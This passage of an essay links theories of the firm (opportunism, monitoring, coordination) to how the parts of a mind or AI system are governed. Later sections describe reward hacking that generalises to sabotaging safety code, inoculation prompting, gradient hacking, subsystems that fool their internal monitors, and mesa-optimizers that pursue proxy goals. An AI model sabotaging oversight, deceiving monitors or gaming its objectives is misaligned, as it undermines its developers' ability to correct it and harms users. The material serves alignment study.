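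The experiment supports the part of the loop in which people resent control and reduce their effort. It doesn't show that control produces opportunism in Williamson's sense, because the agents had no opportunity to lie. An agent who responds to a minimum of 5 by giving 5 is ungenerous, but the principal can see exactly what the agent gave.

Later experiments found weaker effects. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 participants. They found hidden costs, but these were usually too small to undermine the benefit of control to the principal.

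The reaction also depends on how the control comes about. Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider found in 2012 that when the two sides can make an informal agreement, a minimum that both have accepted often doesn't reduce effort. In another such experiment, effort fell when the principal imposed a minimum on the agent alone, but not when the minimum bound both of them. The minimum can require the agent to give up the same number of points in each case, so people seem to respond to what the rule implies about them.

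Research in workplaces has found something similar. In *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust -- and Puts Managers in a Bind*, Thiel, McClean and colleagues (2024) report two studies of electronic monitoring. Employees performed worse and broke more rules when supervisors used monitoring for control than when supervisors used the data to give feedback that would help employees develop. The rule-breaking is closer to what Ghoshal and Moran predicted than anything in the point-giving game, and it suggests that the loop they described occurs in some firms. The studies and the experiments together also suggest that a firm can check people without starting the loop, as long as they don't take the checks as an accusation.

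### What carries over to the parts of a mind

The loop can only occur if those being controlled can take offence. Employees change their behaviour when their view of the firm changes, and that view depends partly on what they think its rules imply about them. Most subprocesses lack anything that could serve as "feelings for the entity". A hippocampus has no view of the person it belongs to, and a program's memory module won't feel distrusted and do the bare minimum if a designer makes the program compare every item from it with an outside record. Ghoshal and Moran's argument therefore gives no reason to expect that checking most subprocesses will make them opportunistic.

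In the earlier chapters' refrigerator example, someone who finds the refrigerator locked at midnight could well be annoyed, and might order a pizza out of spite. This is not an exception, because the whole person is annoyed, at a particular time of day. Temporary selves like the planner and the doer can have attitudes because each has the use of an entire mind, which a visual area or a memory module lacks.

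Checks can still change how a part that learns behaves, even if it feels no resentment. Suppose a memory module gets more computing time whenever it passes an audit, and the audit covers only recent memories. The module will probably become accurate about recent memories and inaccurate about older ones, because nothing rewards it for the older ones. An observer might mistake this for step 3 of the loop, in which staff do only what the checks measure, but the remedy is different. Employees who feel distrusted may improve if their manager removes the checks, whereas removing the audit would also remove the module's incentive to be accurate about recent memories. The module needs an audit that covers all its memories or samples them at random.

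### How the framing of a shortcut changes what a model learns

The closest result in AI concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a training task by taking a shortcut its designers didn't want. For example, a model that has to write a working program might make the test software stop early and report success. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the consequences in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025).

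They trained a language model on documents describing such tricks, then gave it programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to cheat on them. It also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and when the researchers asked it to work on the code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

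They then repeated the training with the same shortcut and the same reward for it, but added one line to the instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. This technique is called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but the bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%.

This looks a little like Ghoshal and Moran's claim that people respond to what a rule implies about them. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that a model has learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding cheating that the model has reason to think is forbidden strengthens the other bad conduct too. Permitting the cheating weakens the association. Similarly, a person who bluffs at poker doesn't usually become more dishonest at home, because everyone at the table has agreed to bluffing.

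But the effect doesn't depend on attitudes towards anyone. Daniel Tan and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training instructions said that the model always speaks Spanish, and that instruction was later removed, the model answered in capitals but in English. Nobody forbids Spanish, so there was nothing to resent. Tan and colleagues suggest that because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, training changes the model's general behavior less. This could also explain much of the result about cheating, without assuming that the model felt trusted.

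The comparison with Ghoshal and Moran is also limited because MacDiarmid and colleagues varied permission, not surveillance. They gave the extra line of instruction to the whole model and measured how the whole model behaved afterwards. They did not test whether any circuit inside it had acquired an interest of its own, or whether a different instruction would have prevented that.

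## The case that hierarchies exist to coordinate, not to restrain

Williamson thought supervision restrains cheating, while Ghoshal and Moran thought it can make people cheat. Other economists think managers would have plenty to do even if nobody cheated, because people in a firm know different things and misunderstand each other. If they are right, the parts of a mind could need direction even if none of them were opportunistic.

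### How an instruction goes wrong

Hodgson (2004), in *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist*, followed an instruction from a principal, who wants something done, to the agent who does it. He accepted that some agents cheat, and he didn't dispute Williamson's view of how many. His chain has five stages:

1. **Intention.** The principal wants something specific.
2. **Wording.** The principal puts this into words, usually as a summary, and may leave things out or make mistakes.
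3. **Reading.** The agent interprets the words using his or her own concepts, which never quite match the principal's.
4. **Adaptation.** The agent decides what to do about the instruction as he or she understands it, and may deliberately change it.
5. **Result.** The agent acts, but can't foresee everything, so the outcome may differ from what he or she meant to do.

The instruction can change at each of the four transitions between these stages. Opportunism can occur only between reading and adaptation, when the agent knowingly departs from the instruction. Even then, the agent may have an honest reason, such as a moral objection or a belief that the instruction would harm the company.

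Hodgson describes a British relative who worked as a personal assistant in an American company. She showed her boss a one-page document, and the boss told her to "post it". In Britain this means "mail it", so she thought she was meant to send the document to its addressee. The boss wanted it on the company notice board. The boss's wording was too brief and her reading was wrong, but neither had anything to gain from the confusion. A longer instruction would have helped here, but long instructions take time to write. Hodgson also argues that no wording can exclude every misreading, because people understand each word through other words.

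Some invented numbers show how much could depend on this. Suppose an instruction survives each of the four transitions 90% of the time, independently of the others. It then survives all four 66% of the time, and this would rise to only 73% if agents never deliberately changed an instruction. But if agents deliberately change 40% of their instructions and the other three transitions are each 99% reliable, perfect obedience would raise the success rate from 58% to 97%. Hodgson's argument shows that opportunism isn't the only source of the problem, but it doesn't show that opportunism is a minor one. He didn't claim to know which case is closer to a real firm, and he left that to empirical research.

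The chain can also occur inside a mind. For example, a planner in a travel-booking program might send requests to a memory module through a channel that carries only three labels at a time.

| Stage | What happens in the program |
|---|---|
| Intention | The planner needs the quiet Lisbon hotel where the user stayed last spring |
| Wording | It sends "hotel, Lisbon, latest" |
| Reading | The module treats "latest" as the newest record, which is a hotel the user looked at yesterday and rejected |
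| Adaptation | None: the module searches for exactly that record |
| Result | It returns a stored booking link, which now leads to a different hotel |

The user ends up in a hotel she has never heard of. Three of the four transitions went wrong, and the module gained nothing from any of them. The designer could fix this by adding a label for past stays, giving "latest" the same meaning in both modules, and having the planner check each link before it books.

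That last check resembles an audit, but it is easier to run than an audit of a dishonest buyer, who can cheat on other days if he knows when the auditor is coming. If the designer doesn't reward the module for passing, the module will make the same mistakes whether or not the check is predictable.

Hodgson similarly distinguished between a manager's role as a gendarme, who polices the staff, and as an educator, who reduces misunderstandings. He thought the two roles could conflict because, like Ghoshal and Moran, he worried that policing could damage trust.

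### Direction as a substitute for teaching

Hodgson's principal already knows what should happen. Harold Demsetz explained in 1988 why such a person would give orders instead of passing on the knowledge behind them. Love, in *On the Opportunism-Independent Theory of the Firm*, treats Demsetz's explanation as the basis for a theory of firms that doesn't assume people are deceitful.

Specialists are useful because other people can use their knowledge without learning it. A structural engineer can tell builders which beam goes where without teaching them engineering. In Demsetz's phrase, "Direction substitutes for education". If the engineer had to teach every builder, there would be little point in having a specialist. Selling the knowledge often fails too, because much of it is background understanding that nobody can write into a contract.

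Directing people can take much less time than teaching them. Suppose it takes 1,000 hours to learn the engineering, and a site has 20 builders. Teaching all of them would take 20,000 hours. Training one engineer, who then spends 5 hours directing each builder, would take 1,100. Demsetz added in 1997 that learning has economies of scale, since one person's knowledge can guide many people's work.

This seems to matter a good deal for minds, where many parts do narrow jobs. A brain region that handles edges and colours doesn't need to represent a person's plans for the afternoon if another region can signal what to look for. But by Demsetz's argument, authority should go to whoever has the relevant knowledge, and that needn't be the same part every time. Hodgson cites work by Alanson Minkler on firms in which a manager could watch everything a worker did and still not understand it. Minkler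 concluded that such firms need to give workers more say. Similarly, the region that detects an oncoming car should probably be able to interrupt the one planning dinner.

Demsetz also argued that firms would combine successive steps of production even in a world where everyone is honourable and nothing unexpected happens, because any activity can be endlessly divided into smaller ones and nobody trades every tiny step. This is true, but it doesn't show that such a world would need hierarchies. A baker who kneads her own dough and then bakes it has combined two steps without anyone giving her orders.

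### Honest disagreement and shared language

Honest people can also disagree about what will work. Conner and Prahalad (1996), in *A Resource-Based Theory of the Firm*, argued that the way people organise their cooperation affects which knowledge they use. In a firm, an employee can act on the manager's judgement instead of his own, which Love regards as essentially Demsetz's idea of direction. Conner and Prahalad added that truthful people may make very different forecasts because nobody can fully convey what they know.

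Suppose a geologist expects to find oil under the northern end of a field, while a driller expects the rock there to break the drill. They both want the well to succeed, and each has told the other everything they can put into words. They still disagree when the work has to start, so somebody has to choose. Conner and Prahalad offered this kind of explanation to complement Williamson's theory rather than replace it.

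In *What Firms Do?* (1996), Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander described people as having an "unsocial sociality", meaning that they pursue their own interests but also want to belong to a group. A firm meets the wish to belong by giving its members a shared identity. That identity comes with shared procedures and a shared language, so members can coordinate and learn from each other more easily than strangers can.

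In an earlier study, Kogut and Zander found that companies tended to license a manufacturing technology to outsiders when it was easy to write down, and to use their own subsidiaries when it wasn't. This fits their theory, but *The Underdetermined Knowledge-Based Theory of the MNC* raises two good objections to the evidence. Kogut and Zander measured the technologies in 1989, although companies had made some of the decisions two or three decades earlier. And a company that plans to license a technology has a reason to write it down, so the decision may have caused the difference in how easy the technologies were to write down. The paper also points out that guilds, universities and open-source programmers develop shared languages without being firms.

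A shared code would help a memory module, because two modules that attach the same meaning to "latest" can safely exchange short messages. A sense of belonging is unlikely to help it.

### Would honest people need a boss?

In reply to Kogut and Zander, Nicolai Foss and Peter Klein imagined honest people working under one factory roof without a common employer. This is a strong reply to the claim that a shared language requires a firm. But Foss and Klein concede that exchanging knowledge can cause friction unrelated to bad incentives, because communication is costly. The economist Richard Langlois counts teaching suppliers what a firm wants among these costs, and Foss and Klein accept that such costs may affect which activities a firm keeps in-house.

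The people under the roof would also have to decide what to do when they disagreed. They could agree to follow one person's decisions, which would give them a hierarchy without a firm. Love reports an example from Birger Wernerfelt, who observed that the crew of a racing yacht submit to authority even though their interests conflict little. They all want to win, and following one person's commands is an efficient way to communicate.

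Foss and Klein's objection is therefore mainly about ownership, and does not settle whether some honest people should direct others. For a mind, only the question of direction matters, because its parts already belong to one system and own nothing.

Williamson gave a different reply. He argued that honest parties would settle their differences by looking for the solution that best served their joint purpose. The geologist and the driller could drill a cheap test hole, or defer to whichever of them had been right more often. This is plausible when people know they disagree and have time to find out who is right. It wouldn't have helped the personal assistant, who had no reason to think there was anything to discuss. It also helps less when delay is expensive. Love notes that a late component can cause such large losses that a firm will prefer to make the component itself, however honest its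 suppliers are.

The two sides are closer than they look, since Williamson allowed that honest people would hand some decisions to those with better information. He thought this would take very little machinery, while Hodgson thought misunderstanding alone would require a good deal.

### When everyone has the same objective

Hodgson conceded in a footnote that his argument assumes the principal and the agent have at least some different aims. If two parties shared the same objective and knew that they did, he wrote, they might need only to consult each other, or perhaps to give one of them authority, and "no more than minimal governance would be necessary."

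He credited this to the shared objective, not to honesty. Even two completely selfish people have no reason to cheat each other if they want exactly the same outcome, because each helps himself by helping the other.

The concession barely weakens Hodgson's argument about firms, because employees want different salaries, hours and careers, and he called the case of identical aims unrealistic. But identical aims could be normal for some minds. The designer of a modular program can reward every module for the same result, and neural network training already works this way. Williamson's comparison of Ashby's brain with team theory also supports this possibility. If the parts of a mind do share an objective, Hodgson's case for governance seems to lose most of its force where it would be most useful.

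But it loses less than the footnote suggests. A common objective removes the agent's selfish reasons for changing an instruction, but it doesn't make the instruction clearer, help the agent read it correctly, or give anyone better foresight. The assistant and her boss presumably both wanted the document to reach the right people. The modules of the travel program could have had identical objectives and still booked the wrong hotel. The parties need minimal policing, but they may still have to communicate a lot. Giving one of them authority also creates a small hierarchy.

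The footnote's other conditions are harder for a mind to meet. People who know that they share an aim can stop guarding against each other and ask questions. A memory module lacks this knowledge and may have no way to ask. A designer who believes that the module shares an aim with the rest of the mind can leave out the safeguards, but if the designer is wrong, there will be no safeguards to catch the error.

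Hodgson was also writing about two parties, who can easily consult. A mind with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts, and it would be wasteful for every pair to confer before each decision. Coase similarly argued that in a firm, one contract with an employer can replace many separate ones. How much central direction this justifies depends on what each part knows and the resources needed to send messages. Economists study this with formal models of teams.

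### Attempts to demote opportunism

Foss himself later gave honest misunderstanding a larger role. In *Moving Opportunism to the Back Seat*, he and Libby Weber argued that bounded rationality causes costly conflicts of its own, and that some kinds of hierarchy make them worse. They described three kinds of conflict:

- **Interpretation.** Groups attach different meanings to the same information. In a drug company, "PC" can mean "placebo control" to researchers, "preclinical" to regulatory staff and "personal computer" to the IT department.
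- **Role.** Two groups each believe that a task is theirs. The print and digital units of the *New York Times* both thought that they controlled the pricing of the paper's iPad edition.
- **Evaluation.** People overrate their own work, or their group's, when they compare it with that of others.

Foss and Weber expected the likelihood of each conflict to depend on how a company divides its staff:

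| Basis of the hierarchy | Interpretation | Role | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function, such as marketing or finance | High | Low | High |
| Product | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Temporary project | Low | High | High |

These are predictions from psychological research, and Foss and Weber didn't test them on companies. The pattern for role conflict suggests that better mutual understanding can have a downside. Engineers and marketers know they see a project differently, so they stop to ask who is doing what, while people with similar views are more likely to assume they already agree. Two modules with overlapping abilities could likewise both respond to the same request, even if neither is trying to take over the other's work.

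Verbeke and Greidanus (2009), in *The End of the Opportunism vs Trust Debate*, studied nine multinational companies and proposed replacing opportunism with a broader idea, bounded reliability, which refers to people's imperfect efforts to keep open-ended commitments. It covers deliberate deceit, but also what they called benevolent preference reversal, in which someone makes a promise sincerely and later gives priority to something else. Kano and Verbeke (2015), in *The Three Faces of Bounded Reliability*, added cases in which people commit to new practices but keep to old ones they identify with. They drew these categories from the historian Alfred Chandler's account of Du Pont and General Motors.

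The remedies for sincere failures differ from those for deceit. Managers can set realistic targets, review them regularly and limit how many new activities people take on. Verbeke and Greidanus acknowledged that their cases couldn't show whether companies without such measures break more commitments.

Lumineau and Verbeke used bounded reliability to criticise Foss and Weber, arguing that a failure to pursue the organisation's goals isn't always a failure to process information. They also cited a study of contracts at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Williamson's theory would count some of these as badly designed, because they were short-term but involved highly specialised investments. Yet they did not lead to opportunism, apparently because suppliers could expect to learn from the work over many years and belonged to a community of scientists. Foss and Weber answered that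 they had never meant to remove opportunism from the theory. Weber, Foss and Lindenberg (2021) then argued in *The Role of Cognition and Motivation in Understanding Internal Governance* that Williamson's theory neglects how motives vary between kinds of hierarchy.

Bounded reliability describes fairly well a person who sincerely resolves in the evening not to snack, but whose priorities have changed by midnight. It is harder to apply to a memory module, which has never made a commitment that it could break. When the module returns the wrong hotel, the designer can instead look for missing information, an ambiguous code or a badly chosen reward.

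## The case that parts of a mind have no interests of their own

In its most general form, the case is that any part of a mind can fail, but no part has anything to gain by failing. If the travel program's memory module returns the wrong hotel, saying that it cheated is only a figure of speech. All subprocesses would then resemble Williamson's obedient robots, which have only the goals that someone sets for them. One argument for this view is philosophical and concerns what it takes to want something. Another is based on how engineers train neural networks.

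### Dividing a mind until nothing in it wants anything

An observer inside the head who looks at an image and knows whose face it is would not explain how a person recognises faces. Philosophers call such an observer a homunculus, or little man. Someone would still have to explain how the homunculus recognises faces, and putting a smaller one inside his head would only postpone the problem.

In *Brainstorms* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that homunculi, or little men in the head, are harmless in a theory if each one is less clever than whatever it helps to explain. A programmer who wants a computer to understand English questions draws a flow chart, with one box for recognising questions, another for ignoring irrelevant readings, and so on. Each box is then broken down into simpler boxes, until a box only has to pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. Dennett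 wrote that "armies of such idiots" do the work, so the theory no longer needs homunculi.

This became known as homuncular functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines functionalism as the doctrine that something is a desire or a thought because of its role in the system, not because of what it is made of. According to Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, the homuncular version adds that the jobs of the parts must be different from the ability they explain and simpler than it, and that the division must continue until the parts do nothing mental.

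The philosopher William Lycan illustrated the method with an imaginary face recogniser, described in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities* (Johnson, 2009). A viewpoint locator works out whether the face is in profile, and an analyser encodes its features. A "librarian" compares the code with stored ones and passes any match to a "public relations officer", which makes the speech system say the name. The analyser consists of a projector, which lays a grid over the face, and a scanner, which records each square as 0 or 1. The scanner contains a light meter, which depends on light-sensitive chemicals. Lycan thought that having a purpose is a matter of degree, and that lower-level parts have less purpose.

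Suppose the librarian seems to be withholding names. A homuncular functionalist has to find simpler parts that produce the withholding, and can't just say that the librarian wants to keep the names to itself. If the cause is a faulty comparison, there is no longer a reason to attribute a motive to the librarian.

But dividing the librarian into mindless pieces doesn't prove that no part of a mind wants anything. People also consist of mindless pieces, chemicals, so the same argument would show that people have no desires. Dennett himself wrote that the homunculi in AI programs "wrest control from each other", and he saw no better way to describe what they do. The method shows that the smallest parts have no desires and that a desire in any larger part needs explaining, but it doesn't settle whether something the size of a memory module could have one.

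Figdor doubts that the parts have to be simpler than the whole. Planets and atomic nuclei both rotate, and nobody finds this puzzling because physicists have equations that define rotation. She thinks mathematical models are beginning to do the same for mental abilities. One of her examples is a 1981 model by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto that describes learning systems as anticipating and predicting. Sutton and Barto suggested that it might apply to groups of neurons as well as to whole animals. If Figdor is right, only evidence can settle whether a part has a given mental ability.

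Johnson's objection to Lycan better supports the case against interests. A cell consists of molecules, but a carrier of hereditary information is a stretch of DNA under another description. If "the librarian" is likewise a description of something that millions of neurons do together, there may be no separate thing in the brain that could have interests.

Computer programs fit the case better still. Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, pointed out that a computer's circuits get their electricity however well they do their jobs, so none of them risks starving. (By then he had come to think that neurons are different, and compete for what they need.)

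### Whether a part of a brain can want anything

In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), the neuroscientist Bennett and the philosopher Hacker deny that it makes sense to say that a brain wants something. They hold that a person wants lunch but the person's brain doesn't, just as an aeroplane flies but its engines don't, although it couldn't fly without them. They call attributing a person's wants to the brain a case of the mereological fallacy, named after mereology, the study of parts and wholes.

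Their reason is that behaviour is our evidence for what someone thinks. We say that a small child thinks the cat is under the sofa because she toddles over and looks for it. A brain region can't search for the cat or look puzzled when it isn't there. *'Only of a Human Being and What Behaves like a Human Being …'* (2024) traces the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who saw a conceptual connection between wanting an apple and the behaviour that shows it, though he denied that the connection was entailment. Bennett and Hacker accept some such descriptions of parts, since a leg can hurt. But they also deny that computers literally remember or calculate, so on their view a program's memory module would not literally remember any more than a hippocampus does.

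If this view is right, the sentence "the hippocampus is cheating" is meaningless rather than false, so looking for evidence for or against it would be pointless.

Dennett replied that parts of the brain do things so strikingly like guessing and deciding that stretching the words to cover them is justified. He argued that a young child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor before she knows much about doctors, and that part of a brain can likewise sort of believe that there is an open door ahead. He called this way of describing things the intentional stance and defended it by saying that it gives scientists hypotheses to test. Bennett and Hacker answered that nobody learns how memory works from being told that the hippocampus sort of remembers. They added that a brain resembles an ocean at least as much as its processes resemble believing, since brains and oceans are both grey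 and wrinkled and have currents running through them.

Dennett's standard can separate useful comparisons from silly ones like the ocean. Suppose someone says the travel program's memory module wants users to book with a particular hotel chain. If it does, then once the designer clarifies what "latest" means, the module should start favouring the chain in some other way, perhaps by failing to find its competitors. If the module merely looks up the newest record, the favouritism should stop, and talk of wanting would add nothing. If the favouritism kept returning in new forms, we would struggle to describe the module without mentioning the chain, whatever verb Bennett and Hacker let us use.

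Bennett and Hacker also say that scientists are free to introduce new concepts. An independent interest is such a concept, because a part can have one without wanting anything. So their objection rules out some careless descriptions, but it doesn't show that every part serves the whole.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies a view close to Dennett's to trained AI systems. This view, which the paper calls goal reductionism, treats a goal as a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. The paper imagines a hospital program in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a second network estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a lawsuit, and the program picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the program chose from an enormous number of plans, Belrose and Pope expect that it would pick ones that happen to receive mistakenly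 low estimates, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. They don't expect it to start blackmailing the hospital's managers, even though it could naturally be described as wanting to avoid lawsuits. The patient would still be badly served, but because of the second network's errors rather than scheming by any part of the program.

### One loss for every part

The argument from training is more precise. A neural network has a large number of adjustable weights, or parameters, *θ*₁, *θ*₂ and so on. The loss *L* measures how badly the network does on its training examples. In gradient descent, the usual training method, a computer works out how quickly the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly while the others stayed put. This rate is the derivative ∂*L*/∂*θ*ᵢ. The computer then changes every parameter by the same rule, where *η*, the learning rate,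 is a small positive number:

Δ*θ*ᵢ = −*η* × ∂*L*/∂*θ*ᵢ

When the changes are small, the loss changes by roughly the sum of their separate effects:

Δ*L* ≈ Σ (∂*L*/∂*θ*ᵢ) × Δ*θ*ᵢ = −*η* × Σ (∂*L*/∂*θ*ᵢ)²

Squares are never negative, so no parameter's share of this sum can raise the loss. The same is true of any group of parameters, and therefore of any part of the network, however one divides it.

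Suppose each part's influence is set by a dial that multiplies its output, and that training adjusts these dials along with the network's other parameters. The numbers below are invented, and the learning rate is 0.1. Turning up the memory's dial would currently make the network perform worse, while turning up the planner's would make it perform better.

| Part | Derivative of the loss | Change to the dial | Effect on the loss |
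|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | +2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Planner | −3 | +0.3 | −0.9 |

Training reduces the memory's influence because more of it would make the network perform worse. A buyer who takes kickbacks profits at his firm's expense, but the memory has no way to gain separately from the network. Training increases the memory's influence only when that lowers the whole network's loss, so to first order, it never strengthens a part for making the whole do worse.

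A part also can't easily protect itself from change. In *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that gradient descent changes both a part's internal circuitry and its connections to everything else, as long as derivatives can pass through them. Millidge adds that gradient descent keeps no record of past credit, so a part's earlier good performance doesn't protect it later.

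The qualification "to first order" matters because real training steps are not infinitely small. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much each parameter's movement raised or lowered the loss on the whole training set, using small networks that classify images. At a typical step, only 50–58% of the parameters that had any effect lowered the loss. In one network, the first-order formula overstated the total fall in the loss about thirteenfold. On average across ten runs, changes to that network's last layer raised the loss on balance over the whole of training, and the network learned better when the researchers stopped training that layer.

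A delay caused this, though it looks like a part prospering at the whole's expense. Engineers often use momentum, which blends each update with earlier ones, so the updates rely on slightly old information. (Training therefore retains a little more of its past than Millidge's description suggests.) Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer was lagging behind the others. When they reduced its momentum, so that its updates relied on newer information, it began to help. A part can therefore do harm throughout training without having anything to gain from it.

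### What the derivation leaves open

Even with tiny steps, the derivation explains which parts training keeps and strengthens, but little about what they compute. A chess network might contain a part that searches for the opponent's strongest reply. Taken alone, that part looks for ways to beat the network, but training would strengthen it because the rest of the network can use its answers to avoid bad moves. In principle, training could favour a part that searches for almost anything, as long as having it lowers the loss.

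The loss also covers only the training examples. In the simplest network that Lan and colleagues studied, about a fifth of the parameters had no effect on the loss, mostly because they were connected to pixels that are blank in every training image. Training doesn't change these parameters. If a later image had ink in those pixels, the parameters connected to them would affect the answer without having been trained to improve it.

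An experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, which Belrose and Pope describe, shows a larger version of the problem. The researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on images outside the training set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training images but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5%, even though bad networks lay close by. Belrose and Pope reasonably take this as a sign that training tends to find networks that work on new cases. But this tendency is an additional fact about training that doesn't follow from the derivation.

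A part that serves the loss may still not serve the people who chose it. Suppose the designers of the travel program train it to maximise completed bookings. Training would then strengthen a part that leaves cancellation fees out of the summary, if users book more often when they don't see them. The user has good reason to feel cheated. But every part of the program is doing what the loss rewards, and the planner has no complaint against the memory. (A part might also learn a proxy goal, which matches the loss in training and comes apart from it later.)

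Finally, the derivation assumes that the same loss reaches every part. This holds when engineers train a whole network at once, but not when they freeze some parts. It also fails when a model writes notes to a file and reads them later, because derivatives normally don't pass through the file. If a designer rewards modules separately, each has its own objective. For brains the assumption is a guess, because it is an open question whether any single measure of success adjusts every part. The argument is therefore strongest for ordinary neural networks and much weaker for people.

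### What to expect if the parts have no interests

If the position is right, the parts of a mind should still make errors, as the travel program's memory did. They should also interfere with each other, because one parameter often affects several tasks. Suppose that increasing a parameter by one unit would raise the loss on spelling by 1 and lower the loss on arithmetic by 3. If the total loss is the sum of the two, training will increase the parameter, and spelling will get worse. Someone who tested only spelling might conclude that the arithmetic part had taken over the spelling part's resources.

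Parts may even compete. As Lan and colleagues gave the last layer increasingly fresh information, it began to "steal progress" from the others, in their phrase, and eventually the neighbouring layers were the ones doing harm. This involved no deception, because the last layer simply reached the available improvements sooner and its neighbours reacted too late.

If parts of a mind have no interests of their own, no part should gain influence by sending false signals while the whole does worse. A false signal alone would not refute the position. A part that detects danger might exaggerate every threat, and training could favour this if missing a real threat is much worse than a false alarm. Strong evidence against the position would be a part whose influence keeps growing even though its exaggerations raise the loss on the same examples used in training, after researchers have ruled out delays,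 noise and overly large training steps.

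## The case that a part can become an optimizer with its own goal

Even when a single loss shapes every part of a neural network, a part might learn to search for ways to reach a goal, and that goal might not be the one the network's designers intended. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019) warn that a mind could then have adversaries inside it as well as outside. They use the term "subsystem alignment" for the task of preventing this.

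### Subgoals that lose sight of the whole

A mind can't solve a hard problem in one step, so it has to split the problem into subgoals and work on each without thinking about all the others. For example, a program that builds houses might have a part that designs staircases. If that part aims only at good staircases, it may design an excellent one that takes up the space of two bedrooms.

The part should therefore aim at good stairs for this particular house. But it can't consider the whole goal of building a house, or the program would have a second house-builder inside it. Instead, the program might score the part by a simpler measure, such as whether a safety checker approves its drawings. The part then does well if the checker approves, even if the stairs are unsafe. Demski and Garrabrant ask how a system can get a subsystem to do a job rather than convince the wider system that it is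 doing it. They connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone tries hard to maximise it.

They think designers may be able to solve this for parts that they build entirely themselves. They worry more about parts that nobody designed.

### A part that forms beliefs and a part that acts

Demski and Garrabrant describe an imaginary agent with two parts. The epistemic part aims only to form accurate beliefs. The instrumental part acts, and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the instrumental part becomes much more capable, it may try to fool the epistemic part.

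A hypothetical heating system shows why. The belief-forming part estimates the room's temperature from a wall sensor. The acting part earns a point for every hour the estimate is at least 20°C and loses points for the energy it uses.

| Action over 10 hours | Actual temperature | Estimated temperature | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the boiler | 20°C | 20°C | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Warm only the sensor | 12°C | 20°C | 10 − 1 = 9 |
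| Do nothing | 12°C | 12°C | 0 |

The acting part scores best by leaving the residents cold. The belief-forming part always aims at the truth, but it believes something false because the acting part controls its evidence.

In a comment on *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), an earlier online version of the argument, the AI researcher Rohin Shah noted that the belief-forming part in this design can't observe the agent's actions. If it could, it would notice the heater next to the sensor and discount the reading. Letting it observe actions is a good fix, but it works only while the belief-forming part understands what it sees. A more capable acting part might find a trick that looks like ordinary heating.

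Demski and Garrabrant therefore want designs to be robust to relative scale, meaning that they don't depend on the parts being similarly powerful. They give the example of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another is trained to detect them. Training can fail if either becomes too strong, because the networks no longer get a useful signal to learn from. Likewise, a mind with intelligent parts shouldn't rely on outsmarting them unless its designers can give a strong explanation of why it always could.

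A belief-forming part could also become too strong. Garrabrant explained in the comments that it might accept a small loss of accuracy now to trick the rest of the agent into giving it more control, which it would then use to make the world more predictable. He thought this was pretty unrealistic. David Manheim gave a more ordinary example: a self-driving car doesn't know how badly it would injure a pedestrian at 35 miles per hour. Finding out would improve its beliefs, but it obviously shouldn't hit someone to do so.

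### How a search can find another searcher

Engineers find it easier to write a program that searches for a good translation system than to write one directly. If the search covers a rich enough range of programs, the program it finds may also do some searching. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) developed this idea into a theory.

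"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches for possibilities that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. The training process is an optimizer, because it searches for parameters that do well on its objective, called the base objective. If it finds a model that is also an optimizer, that model is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective the model uses in its search is its mesa-objective.

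These objectives can differ because training selects a model by its behaviour, and different objectives can produce the same behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and would score equally well either way. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that seeks red things would navigate skilfully to the furniture.

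*The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019) describes a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. The robot cleans floors well until it discovers that it can collect dust more effectively by vacuuming the soil in a potted plant.

Hubinger and colleagues expect mesa-optimizers mainly where tasks are diverse. Their simple model measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. Training has *P* bits to spend on *N* different situations, each of which requires completely different behaviour. It can spend them on preparing responses in advance, which divides the effort among all the situations. Or it can spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a model that does *x* bits of searching for itself in whatever situation it meets. Training then picks the *x* that maximises the total for each situation:

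(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Suppose that *P* is 100 and that *f*(*x*) is *x*², so each extra bit of searching ability costs more than the last.

| Number of situations | Best *x* | Bits prepared in advance, per situation | Total per situation | Total without any searching by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

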